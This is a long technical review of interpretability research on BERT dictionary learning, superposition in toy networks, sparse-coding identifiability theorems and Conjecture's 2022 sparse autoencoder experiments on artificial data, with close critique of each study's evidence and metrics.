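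The appendix gives 15 of the factor's top contexts at layer 4, and they don't quite fit the label "leaving, exiting". In one, a man "left everything to his son". In others, a government has left thousands of people unemployed, and an author has left a story unfinished. "Left" is a verb in all of these, which is consistent with the test on the Brown corpus, but the factor seems to follow the part of speech rather than one sense of the verb.

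Other low-level factors have similar problems. The researchers describe factor 33 as "light" in the sense of what makes things visible, and call a "light-brown" car a rare exception. But the 15 contexts in the appendix also include a "light-industrial building". Factor 16 is supposed to represent "park" as a personal name, yet its contexts include theme park guests and the Central Park zoo. Factor 47 covers several words, including "tree", "trees" and "plants", so a low-level factor can also represent a group of words with related meanings.

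### Patterns in phrases and sentences

The researchers called the factors that peak later "mid-level". For ten of these, they counted how many of the top 200 contexts at each layer fit their description of the factor's pattern.

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 6 (%) | Layer 8 (%) | Layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit exchange with parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
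| 50 | Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86 | Consecutive years in names of football seasons | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | A person's career followed by their name | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| 193 | Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 195 | Lists of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
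| 225 | Places in the US, as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

"Unit exchange" means a measurement followed by its conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". The researchers had not expected BERT to have a factor for this, so it is a good example of what a probe with conventional labels would miss. At layers 4 and 6, none of the top 200 contexts contained the full pattern, but the factor was active on pieces of it, such as numbers and parentheses. Yun and colleagues conclude that the pattern develops gradually. The percentages are also consistent with BERT using this direction for numbers in parentheses in the middle layers and for something more specific later.

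These figures are stronger evidence for some patterns than for others. Few random sentences from Wikipedia contain a unit conversion, so 95.5% is strong evidence that factor 13 is related to unit conversions at layer 10. The pattern for factor 42, "something unfortunate happened", is much broader. Its contexts include deaths, a fire, a broken foot, drink-driving charges and street crime. Many ordinary sentences would also fit this pattern, and the researchers give no figure for a random sample. They also don't explain who judged the contexts, or whether the judges knew which factor each one came from.

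Some of the top 200 contexts also come from the same passage, so they are not independent observations. For factor 50, the appendix gives 15 contexts from only ten passages, because five passages appear twice with slightly different start or end points. A factor that responded strongly to a few unusual passages would therefore look more consistent than it is.

The percentages measure how many of a factor's top contexts fit its description. They don't measure how many examples of the pattern activate the factor, so factor 13 could be inactive on thousands of unit conversions and still have the same score in the table.

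Sometimes a factor's label misses what its contexts have in common. The researchers call factor 99 "past tense", but in all 15 of its contexts a critic, a publication, a ratings board or a company judges or releases something, such as when *Rolling Stone* ranks a song or Columbia Records puts out a single. A factor for the past tense in general should also be active in sentences about armies that retreated or politicians who resigned. Factor 24 has the label "male name", but its contexts include the scientific names of a mushroom and a dinosaur.

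### Editing sentences to test a description

The researchers examined the top contexts for factor 35, which they describe as "consecutive adjective", and then tested it further. They took one of its strongest examples at layer 8, from a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", edited it in several ways, and measured how the factor's coefficient changed. They also tried an unrelated sentence and one they had written themselves.

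| Text | Coefficient of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| New sentence about an "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" book | 7.9 |
| Three of the adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral words: "natural", "smooth", "rock", "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the adjectives replaced with BERT's unknown-word token | 5.3 |
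| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

This is a better test than reading top contexts because a wrong description can fail it. The new sentence is particularly useful evidence because the researchers wrote it to fit the description, and the factor responded strongly. They conclude that the factor activates more strongly the closer a text is to the pattern.

The results for the neutral words don't fit this conclusion well. These words leave the list as long as before, yet they lower the coefficient more than removing three adjectives does. One reason may be that "rock" is not really an adjective. But the results also suggest that the factor depends on opinion as well as grammar. Words of praise and words of criticism both gave high coefficients, and the album and book sentences both sound like reviews. Testing a phrase such as "a small, wet, brown dog", which has several adjectives but no opinion,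 could have separated the two explanations. Each kind of edit was tested on only one sentence, so small differences between the coefficients don't mean much.

### Repetition, biographies and topics

The researchers could not use the importance curves to distinguish mid-level factors from high-level ones, which depend on longer stretches of text, so they had to read the contexts. To make this easier, they used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output.

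Here the output is the coefficient of one factor at one position in a passage. LIME makes many copies of the passage, replaces a random selection of tokens in each copy with the unknown-word token, and computes the coefficient again. It then fits a linear model that predicts the coefficient from which tokens remain:

coefficient ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_T z_T

In this formula, T is the number of tokens, and z_t is 1 if token t is kept and 0 if it is masked. The fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Copies more similar to the original, measured by cosine similarity, count more in the fit. If r of the T tokens remain, the similarity is √(r/T), so a copy with a quarter of its tokens left has a similarity of 0.5. The researchers ran the procedure twice, the second time using only the positions with the largest weights in the first run. A saliency map shows the results, with tokens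 that raise the coefficient in red and tokens that lower it in green.

Yun and colleagues named factor 297 the "repetitive pattern detector". Its two main examples are a passage in which the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice, and a list of airline passengers in which one phrase appears three times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects nearly identical vectors at layer 10 regardless of what they represent. If so, the factor represents an abstract relation between parts of a text, which would be difficult to find by looking for particular words.

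The contexts in the appendix make the description less certain. Some are clearly repetitive, such as a list of songbooks that differ only in number and year. Others are ordinary prose in which a name recurs, such as the plot summary of a science fiction film that mentions the villain Ba'al five times. Most long passages about one character would repeat a name this way.

The saliency map can't show whether a factor compares phrases, because LIME uses a linear model. Suppose a factor has a coefficient of 1 when phrases A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. If the random masks hide each phrase half of the time, the regression gives each phrase a weight of about ½. It gives the same weights for a factor that adds ½ for each phrase without comparing them. The unknown-word token may also have an effect of its own, which LIME would attribute to the missing words. In the sentence about the album,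 replacing three adjectives with the token lowered the coefficient of factor 35 to 5.3, while removing three lowered it only to 7.8. A more direct test would be to replace one copy of a repeated phrase with a different phrase of the same length.

Factor 322 is active at the beginning of biographies. Nearly all of its contexts in the appendix contain a phrase like "was born on" or a pair of dates after a name, which supports this description. Its saliency maps highlight birth dates, names, family relations and careers, which the researchers regard as mid-level information that BERT has combined into a high-level pattern. It is less clear whether the factor needs this combination, for the same reason as with the repeated phrases.

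The appendix also contains two topic factors, one for war and one for music production. The researchers describe high-level factors as long-range dependencies, but a topic doesn't have to depend on distant parts of the text. A single word such as "battalion" could be enough to show that a passage is about war, whereas a repetition involves at least two places in the text.

### The website and the missing measurements

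Yun and colleagues presented dictionary learning as a visualisation tool to supplement probes. They called the factors "relatively reliable" and hoped that they would provide new insights, but did not claim to have found BERT's true features. Many of the gaps in their evidence matter less for a tool that suggests hypotheses than they would for that claim.

The paper and its appendices show about 25 factors, and Yun and colleagues write in the published version that they built the website to reduce "cherry-picking" bias. Visitors can enter the number of any available factor, choose a layer, and see the 200 contexts with the largest coefficients, along with the factor's importance curve. They can also ask for a random factor from each level. This lets anyone estimate how many factors have a recognisable theme, a figure that Arora and Zhang reported for their word vectors but Yun and colleagues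 did not. The researchers also released their code, which credwood adapted from BERT to other transformer models in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*.

The website also shows only the strongest contexts, so it doesn't solve the problem of weak activations. A factor contributes to the reconstruction whenever its coefficient is above zero, and most of those contributions may be much smaller than those in the top 200 contexts. Factor 13 could be weakly active on many kinds of numbers, or on text unrelated to numbers. Finding out would require sampling contexts from the whole range of coefficients. The researchers came closest with factor 30, when they plotted its coefficient for every "left" in the test, but they didn't examine its weaker activations on other words.

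The paper and its appendices don't report a reconstruction error or the average number of active factors per vector, so readers can't tell how much of BERT's activity the dictionary explains. The researchers introduce their method with Zhang's decomposition of "apple", in which the largest coefficient, 0.42, belongs to a remainder called "other". They don't give a complete decomposition of any activation vector from BERT, so the remainder for BERT could be larger or smaller.

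The 2021 study also doesn't report repeating the training from a different starting point, a check that Arora and colleagues ran on their atoms. Without it, we don't know whether another run would find factors for unit conversions and biographies again or divide the same activation vectors differently.

Finally, the researchers edited input text, which shows what activates a factor, but they never removed a factor from BERT's activation vectors to see how the output changes. This test would be fairly simple because BERT was originally trained to predict missing words. One could subtract factor 30 from the vector for "left" at layer 4 and check whether the model's predictions for the surrounding words change as if "left" were no longer a verb. If they didn't change, the factor would still be useful for classifying "left", but BERT might not be using it.

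## When can hidden features be recovered at all?

Yun and colleagues wanted factors that people could read. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues set a more demanding goal in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which was to list every feature a network uses. Their main motive was safety. Showing that a model will never deliberately deceive people requires a claim about the whole network, and a complete list of features would help support it. They expected models to have features for deception, since modeling the world requires representing it, so a more realistic claim is that these features play no part in certain computations.

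When the goal is visualisation, a dictionary with 500 readable elements is useful even if it misses 5,000 other features or blends some of them together. But such a dictionary can't show that a feature is absent.

### Superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues began with artificial data. Each feature has a strength of zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list of strengths, α, into a shorter vector x and then tries to restore it:

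x = Wα, α̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, so W has the same role as the dictionary Φ. Training minimises the squared error in the restored strengths, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important. The researchers can read W directly, so they know exactly how the network stores each feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" compared a network that has a ReLU with one that doesn't. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much like PCA. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions.

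A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows why superposition works better when features are sparse. Let p be the probability that each feature is active. The network could store feature 1 and always guess the average for feature 2, with an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could use superposition, setting x = α₁ − α₂ and reading positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2. This makes mistakes only when both features are active, and its expected squared error is p²/3. If both features are always active, the error is 0.083 without superposition and 0.333 with it. If each is active 5% of the time, the errors are 0.016 and 0.0008, so the error with superposition is about 19 times lower.

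Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, and there is little doubt that ordinary training can produce superposition in toy models like these. The evidence for large models is less direct. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that real networks, like one of their toy models, contain a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but they expected the detailed geometry to generalise less well.

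### Three ways to deal with superposition

One remedy is to train models that have no superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden values removes superposition but increases the error. The increase could be much larger in a language model, which may have many features that occur less than once in a million tokens and are therefore able to share dimensions with little interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models might reduce this increase in error, because they run only a few blocks of neurons on each token and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

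The second remedy is to leave the model as it is and look for an overcomplete dictionary afterwards. This is the sparse coding problem that Yun and colleagues had tried to solve for BERT. Its great advantage is that it can't damage the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues list four difficulties:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for. In a model without superposition, one could count the neurons.
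- The dictionary elements are not components of the network. Researchers would still have to work out how the network's weights act on them.
- The computation could be enormous. For a large model, they imagine a table of activations for millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and a dictionary with a thousand or more times as many elements as there are neurons.
- Training has already determined how much the features overlap. A method that acts during training can use interference between features as a pressure against superposition, but a method applied afterwards has to accept whatever overlap it finds.

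A mixture of the two would train a model with less superposition, then find a dictionary for what remains. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, because if training has found the best amount for the model's performance, the loss is flat around that point. They thought all three approaches would work on their toy networks but be very difficult for large language models.

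### Good reconstruction without recovery

The second remedy raises three separate mathematical problems. Reconstruction means finding any dictionary and codes whose product is close to the activation vectors. Sparse inference means finding the correct coefficients for a known dictionary. Feature recovery means finding the correct dictionary from the activation vectors alone. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations closely can still contain entirely wrong features.

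If two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives r₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and r₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). If negative coefficients are allowed, every point in the plane is an exact sum of multiples of these two vectors. For example, d₁ = 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂. The rotated dictionary therefore reconstructs any data in the plane with zero error. But each true direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest element, below the 0.90 that Bal required to count a feature as recovered.

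The L1 penalty can distinguish the two dictionaries if the features often occur alone. Suppose an active feature always has strength 1. When one feature is active, the penalty is 1 with the true dictionary and 1.41 with the rotated one. When both are active, the penalties are 2 and 1.41, because d₁ + d₂ = 1.41r₁. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the true dictionary has the lower average penalty only when p is below about 0.59. Above that, the rotated dictionary has the lower average penalty, and more data won't help.

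Merging is a harder problem. If the two features always occur together with equal strength, the single element r₁ can replace both. It reconstructs every vector exactly, with a smaller penalty than the true pair, and the data contain no evidence that there were two features.

Dictionary learning also has a trivial solution in which every training vector has its own dictionary element, like the extreme case that Subramanian and colleagues described for words. Gribonval and Schnass mention this solution in *Dictionary Identification* (2009) when they discuss how much data is necessary.

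Swapping two dictionary elements along with their coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, as does reversing the signs of an element and its coefficients. Even a successful method therefore can't recover the order of the elements or, unless the coefficients must be non-negative, their signs. Theorems about recovery ignore these differences.

### A guarantee for a known dictionary

Sparse inference has a simple guarantee. Let x = Φα exactly, where α has k non-zero coefficients and the elements of Φ have length 1. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different elements, a quantity called the mutual coherence. If

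k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then α is the unique sparsest code for x, and it also has the smallest L1 penalty of all exact codes. An efficient algorithm can therefore find it, even though searching directly for the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning*, cite several papers from the early 2000s for this result.

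The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Any other exact code is α + v for some non-zero v with Φv = 0.
2. The inner product of Φv with element i is also zero. It contains vᵢ itself plus the other entries of v, each multiplied by a cosine no larger than μ. So |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), which rearranges to |vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).
3. The entries of v at the k active positions therefore add up to at most kμ/(1 + μ) of ‖v‖₁, which is less than half when k satisfies the condition.
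4. Adding v can lower the penalty only at those k positions. It raises the penalty by a larger amount everywhere else, so α + v has a higher penalty than α.

If another code with k or fewer active elements gave the same x, the argument would apply to that code too. Each would then have a smaller penalty than the other, which is impossible.

For the three directions in the plane from the first section, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. This agrees with the earlier example, where L1 minimisation replaced features 1 and 2 with a negative amount of feature 3.

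For 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the sizes researchers used for artificial data later in 2022, a typical pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 in absolute value, but the largest value among the 130,816 pairs is about 0.28. The bound is then (1 + 3.57)/2 ≈ 2.3, so recovery is guaranteed for at most two active features. Carefully chosen directions could have a lower coherence, but no set of 512 directions in 256 dimensions can go below about 0.044, which would guarantee recovery with up to 11 active features.

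Geng and colleagues call the guarantee pessimistic compared with typical cases. It has to hold for the worst possible combination of elements, and μ depends on a single pair that may rarely be active together. With random directions and no noise, L1 minimisation usually succeeds at this size with dozens of active elements. Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, are also more favourable. Elhage and colleagues use one in which the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k log(m/k), where m is the number of features. For 512 features with 5 active, this expression is about 23. The result omits a constant factor, so 23 is not a precise requirement, but 256 dimensions would probably be ample.

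### What is proved about learning the dictionary

Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data in 2022 cited a textbook by Wright and Ma (2020), *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models*, for a proof that L1 minimisation can recover ground-truth features. They cited chapter 3, which is about recovering sparse coefficients when the dictionary is known. The chapter therefore supports the inference step but doesn't explain why an autoencoder should find the right dictionary.

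In principle, the data can determine an unknown dictionary. Earlier work had shown this for vectors with at most k active elements, given k + 1 suitable examples of every possible combination of k elements. For 512 features with 5 active at a time, there are about 288 billion combinations, so this would take about 1.7 trillion vectors, too many for any practical method.

Gribonval and Schnass greatly reduced the number of vectors needed, but for an easier problem. They assumed no noise and a dictionary of m elements in m dimensions. Each coefficient is independently non-zero with probability p, and the non-zero coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the elements do not overlap too much, the true dictionary is typically a local minimum of the L1 penalty once the number of vectors is proportional to m log m. The permitted overlap shrinks as p grows. Some vectors can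 have many active features, as long as enough of the others are sparse.

A local minimum is a point where no small change improves the result. If the true dictionary is a local minimum, an algorithm that starts close enough to it should find it, but one that starts elsewhere might reach a different solution. In two-dimensional simulations, Gribonval and Schnass found no false minima in typical cases. They left overcomplete dictionaries as an open problem.

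Geng and colleagues extended the local result to overcomplete dictionaries. Their theorem requires k to be below a constant divided by μ, much as in the guarantee for a known dictionary, and below a fixed fraction of the number of elements. The number of vectors it requires grows faster than m³k, so doubling the number of elements raises the requirement at least eightfold. This is probably far more than necessary. Their simulations, which included overcomplete dictionaries, used 5m log m vectors, or about 16,000 for 512 elements, and the method went quite sharply from succeeding to failing as the number of active elements increased.

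The proof's assumptions don't match a sparse autoencoder, though. It requires coefficients that average zero and have the same variance for every dictionary element. An autoencoder with a ReLU has only non-negative coefficients, so their average is above zero, and some features of real text are presumably much stronger or more common than others.

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), Spielman, Wang and Wright gave a guarantee that doesn't depend on the starting point, again assuming no noise and as many elements as dimensions. If each element is active on 5% of the vectors, the list of one element's coefficients across the dataset is 5% non-zero. Adding the lists for two independent elements gives a list that is almost 10% non-zero. Single elements therefore produce the sparsest lists, so the algorithm searches for the sparsest lists among linear combinations of the data's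 coordinates. It replaces the count of non-zero entries with an L1 norm, which turns each search into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

In n dimensions, the Er-SpUD algorithm recovers the dictionary with high probability if each vector has, on average, at most about √n active elements, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 256 dimensions, √n is 16. The original proof needs about n² log² n vectors. Adamczak (2016) showed in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* that a version of the method works with about n log n, the best possible apart from a constant.

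This approach doesn't work for superposition because it requires each element's record to be a linear combination of the coordinates. When there are as many elements as dimensions, one can find these combinations by undoing the mixing. But 256 coordinates can't produce 512 independent records, so with 512 features in 256 dimensions, most of the records the algorithm looks for are not linear combinations of the coordinates.

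Non-negativity can also favour single features. Whittington and colleagues proved in 2022 that units tend to represent one factor each when their activity must be non-negative, their energy use is penalized, and the factors vary independently. Suppose two features, a and b, vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared activities. If each feature has its own unit, the average penalty is 0.67. A pair of rotated units would represent (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The second can be negative, so it needs an added constant of 0.71, which raises the average penalty to 1.17. Without the non-negativity constraint, no constant would be needed and both pairs would have the same penalty. The ReLU in a sparse autoencoder imposes a similar constraint, but the L1 penalty is different, and the argument doesn't explain how an encoder could separate more features than the input has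 dimensions.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

More recent work directly examines whether features are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely apart from trivial changes such as reordering. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability for any ratio of features to dimensions, including superposition, without assuming that the number of features is known. Among other conditions, the result requires a limit on how many features each data point contains and at least as many data points as features.

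Because the number of features is unknown, the theorem identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. This is a sensible choice, but the network might use a different set. In the merging example, the smallest set has one element where the network has two features. Identifiability is a property of the data and the model of how they arose, so it does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent will find that set.

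*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the solutions minimising an autoencoder's loss generally fail to recover the true features completely, except under extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. The three directions in the plane give an example of failure with two active features. Suppose the encoder takes the inner product of x with each direction and sets negative results to zero. For x = 2d₁, the inner products are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is correct. For x = 3d₁ + d₂, they are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the code gives feature 1 a strength of 2.5 instead of 3 and omits feature 2.

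The theorem for extreme sparsity also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. This is a severe restriction, because n dimensions allow at most 2n such directions. In 256 dimensions the maximum is 512, which requires 256 mutually orthogonal pairs of opposite directions. Among 512 random directions, about half of all pairs have a positive inner product. The usual test conditions are also much less sparse than the theorem requires. If 512 independent features have an average of 5 active at a time, only about 4% of inputs have fewer than two active features. The theorem may help explain why autoencoders work on very sparse data, but it can't account for their success under these conditions.

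*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, treats the dictionary and the encoder as separate obstacles. A sparse code is unique only if the dictionary has low coherence or a similar property, and according to the paper, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn meet this requirement. The usual encoder also appears to miss the full sparse coding solutions, a shortfall called the amortisation gap, and the practical theory of identifiability covers only those solutions. The paper changes the autoencoder's design to bring it closer to that theory.

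## Did sparse autoencoders recover known features in the 2022 toy data?

No theorem guaranteed that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would find the right features when several were active at once. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested the method on artificial data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They chose a set of features, mixed them into vectors resembling a network's activations, trained autoencoders on the vectors, and compared the learned dictionaries with the original features.

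The sparse autoencoder recovered nearly all the known features in the toy data, over a fairly wide range of settings. The researchers who ran the experiment had thought it might well reconstruct the data with the wrong directions, and a couple of others working on the problem weren't sure what to expect either.

### Making the data

The researchers generated the data in six steps:

1. Pick 512 directions at random in a space of 256 dimensions, each of length 1. These are the ground-truth features.
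2. Draw 512 numbers, one per feature, from a multivariate normal distribution with a random but fixed covariance matrix. Convert each number to a value between 0 and 1, namely the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below it. These values are preliminary probabilities.
3. Multiply each probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the feature's position in the list, so that some features are much more common than others.
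4. Rescale all the probabilities so that an average of 5 features out of 512 are active at a time.
5. Decide at random, using these probabilities, whether each feature is active.
6. Give each active feature a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and add up the features' directions multiplied by their strengths.

For example, if features 17, 203 and 340 are active with strengths 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the vector is 0.9f₁₇ + 0.4f₂₀₃ + 0.2f₃₄₀. The data has no noise, so the sparse coding model holds exactly.

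The exponential decay can make the frequencies very unequal. With a factor of 0.99 per feature, the first feature would be active on about one vector in 20 and the last on about one in 3,400. An autoencoder would then have few examples from which to learn the last feature.

The number of active features also varies between vectors. About an eighth of the vectors have at most two active features, the most the coherence bound covers for random directions at this size.

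### How correlated were the features?

Features in a language model presumably tend to occur together, as "battalion" and "infantry" do. The researchers added correlations to the toy data to imitate this, but a reader objected, and Sharkey agreed, that step 2 correlates only the features' probabilities of being active. Given those probabilities, feature 1 being active doesn't make feature 2 any more or less likely to be active.

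The objection is correct as stated, but the activations could still have been correlated. Suppose the researchers drew new probabilities for every vector, and the probabilities for features 1 and 2 were correlated. If feature 1 is active on a vector, its probability there was probably high, and so was feature 2's. Someone who sees only the activations would therefore find a correlation between them.

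The correlation between features would be very weak, though. The preliminary probabilities are roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Even if two features always had identical preliminary probabilities, one being active would make the other only 4/3 times as likely to be active, because the average of u² is 1/3 and the square of the average of u is 1/4. A feature normally active on 1% of vectors would be active on 1.3% of those containing its partner. Most pairs would be more weakly correlated than this. And if the researchers drew the probabilities once for the whole dataset, which is another way to read their description of "a single sample", the activations would be independent.

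A dictionary is likely to merge features that often occur together, and the toy data barely tested whether an autoencoder can separate them. In his reply, Sharkey wrote that such features almost certainly exist in language models.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The researchers used the basic sparse autoencoder, with coefficients c = ReLU(Wx + b) and reconstruction Dc, where the columns of D are the dictionary elements. They rescaled each column to length 1 whenever they computed a reconstruction, and gave the decoder no bias. They initialised the directions orthogonally, to make them overlap as little as possible, and trained with Adam, a common version of gradient descent.

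The loss is

(1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) ‖c‖₁

Here h is the number of dimensions, J is the number of dictionary elements, and α sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The loss does not include the ground-truth features, so the autoencoder is not directly trained to recover them.

Because of the two averages, α is on a different scale from λ in the usual objective, which adds up the squared errors and the coefficients instead. Multiplying the whole loss by h doesn't change which solution is best, and gives

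‖x − Dc‖² + (αh/J) ‖c‖₁

λ is αh/J, which is α/2 with 256 dimensions and 512 elements. The coefficient of an isolated feature comes out too small by λ/2, or α/4. At α = 0.1, the error is 0.025, compared with an average strength of 0.5.

By a rough calculation, the penalty is a modest addition to the loss. The true code for a typical vector has coefficients that add up to 2.5, which gives a penalty of about 0.0005 at α = 0.1. An autoencoder that returned zeros for every input would have an average error of about 0.0065, so the penalty is about 7.5% of that error.

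### How one encoder pass can separate 512 features

Despite the amortisation gap, even a simple encoder can estimate feature strengths reasonably well when the features are random directions in 256 dimensions. If its weights are the true feature directions, it takes the inner product of the input with each feature. This gives the feature's strength plus interference from the others if the feature is active, and only interference if it is inactive.

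Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√256, or about 0.06 in magnitude. Five active features with random strengths therefore produce interference of about ±0.08. If the bias removes everything below 0.24, three times that amount, roughly one of the 507 inactive features will still appear active on a typical vector. The encoder will also miss about a quarter of the active features because they are too weak.

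These codes have obvious errors, but the errors vary randomly from vector to vector, while the correct features recur. This probably helps the decoder learn accurate directions even from inaccurate coefficients. A trained encoder can also do better than this one, because its weights don't have to equal the feature directions.

### Mean max cosine similarity

To measure recovery, the researchers used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each ground-truth feature, they found the learned element with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these values over all the features:

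MMCS = (1/512) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Here fᵢ is a ground-truth feature and dⱼ is a learned element. The maximum is necessary because the autoencoder can learn the features in any order. A score of 1 means every feature has an exact copy in the dictionary.

The lowest realistic mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is about 0.19, the score expected from a dictionary of 512 random elements. The elements' cosine similarities to a given feature average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, and the largest of 512 such values is typically about 3.04 standard deviations above the average. With 4,096 random elements, the MMCS rises only to about 0.22, so extra elements alone can't account for a score near 1.

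However, an untrained dictionary made of copies of the data can score much higher than this. A data vector with five equally active features has a cosine similarity of about 1/√5, or 0.45, to each of them. Pierre Peigné, a researcher in the SERI MATS training programme, later initialised the autoencoder with samples of the data. According to the discussion of *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (April 2023), MMCS then started higher, but the autoencoder reached full recovery at about the same time. A mid-scale score is better than chance but doesn't mean that the autoencoder has separated the features.

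The average can also hide differences between features. Tom Lieberum, a research engineer at DeepMind who had discussed the results with his team, asked to see the whole distribution. The MMCS would be 0.80 if three quarters of the features had perfect matches and the rest had only chance matches, but it would also be 0.80 if every feature had a match of 0.80. The distinction matters less near the top of the scale. At an MMCS of 0.98, at most about 13 of the 512 features could be at chance level. But some features were much rarer than others, and those 13 might all be rare ones.

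MMCS also ignores every learned element that isn't the closest match for some feature. A dictionary of 4,096 elements could score 1 by containing one perfect copy of each feature, even if the other 3,584 elements were duplicates, blends of several features or meaningless directions. Conjecture's team acknowledged the problem with duplicates and planned to look for better measures. Reversing the calculation to measure how close each learned element is to a true feature would expose blends and meaningless directions, but not duplicates, since every copy of a feature would score 1.

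MMCS also doesn't measure whether the coefficients are correct. An autoencoder could learn every direction correctly and still activate the wrong elements on a particular input, as the simple encoder above often would. The high scores in the toy experiment are therefore evidence only that the decoder found the right dictionary.

### The range of penalties that worked

The researchers first gave the autoencoder the same number of elements as there were features and varied the penalty strength, α. Recovery was best for α between about 0.03 and 0.3, which they called a "Goldilocks zone". Too many elements were active at once below this range, and too few above it.

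With a weak sparsity penalty, an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well but recover the features poorly. For example, its dictionary could consist of the 256 coordinate axes and their 256 opposites, with an encoder that uses the same directions and no bias. If the first coordinate of x is 0.3, the element for the first axis has a coefficient of 0.3 and its opposite has 0, while if the coordinate is −0.3, the opposite element is active instead. This autoencoder has the right number of elements and reconstructs every vector perfectly, but its MMCS is about 0.19, no better than that of a random dictionary.

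Only the penalty counts against this solution, which uses about 256 active elements per vector where the true code uses five. Its coefficients add up to roughly 16 on average, compared with 2.5 for the true code. But the true dictionary still leaves some reconstruction error because the encoder's codes are imperfect. If α is small enough, this error outweighs the difference in the penalty, and the useless dictionary has the lower total loss. The researchers likewise warned against judging recovery by reconstruction loss.

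α has an upper limit because a strong penalty removes information the autoencoder needs to learn the features. At α = 0.3, shrinkage is 0.075, so the penalty would remove isolated features weaker than 0.075, about 7.5% of all activations. It would remove a quarter of them at α = 1 and all of them at α = 4. The autoencoder would lose much of the information it needs well below α = 4.

A tenfold range is encouraging because it leaves some room for error, but it is specific to this data. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, pointed out that every feature in the experiment had strengths on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and asked why this should hold in a real network. Sharkey replied that there was no principled reason it should, and suggested adding features with different scales to the toy data.

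If a feature's strengths ranged only from 0 to 0.1, the penalty would remove three quarters of its activations at α = 0.3, which is still inside the successful range for the original data. At α = 0.03, it would remove only 7.5%. In a network with both strong and weak features, a penalty that suits the strong ones may therefore be too high for the weak ones, and the range that works for all of them would be narrower.

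### Larger dictionaries and the division by J

Since the number of features in a real network is unknown, the researchers also fixed α at 0.1 and trained dictionaries of different sizes. A dictionary with too few elements can't match every feature well. With 256 elements, even perfect copies of half the features would give an MMCS of only about 0.59. But dictionaries with one to eight times as many elements as features recovered the features almost completely, and MMCS fell only slowly as the size increased.

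This suggests that someone who doesn't know the number of features can make the dictionary larger than necessary. For the reasons above, though, the scores don't show what the extra elements represented. If an eight-times-larger dictionary recovered every feature but also contained thousands of blends, a researcher with no ground truth would have to work out which elements were real features.

When the researchers varied the penalty α and the dictionary size J together, they found that larger dictionaries needed larger values of α. On a log-log plot, the value of α at which training failed followed a straight diagonal line. Charlie Steiner found this puzzling. He wrote in a comment that adding useless elements to a dictionary shouldn't change how much losing a useful one raises the loss, and he asked whether the researchers were dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere.

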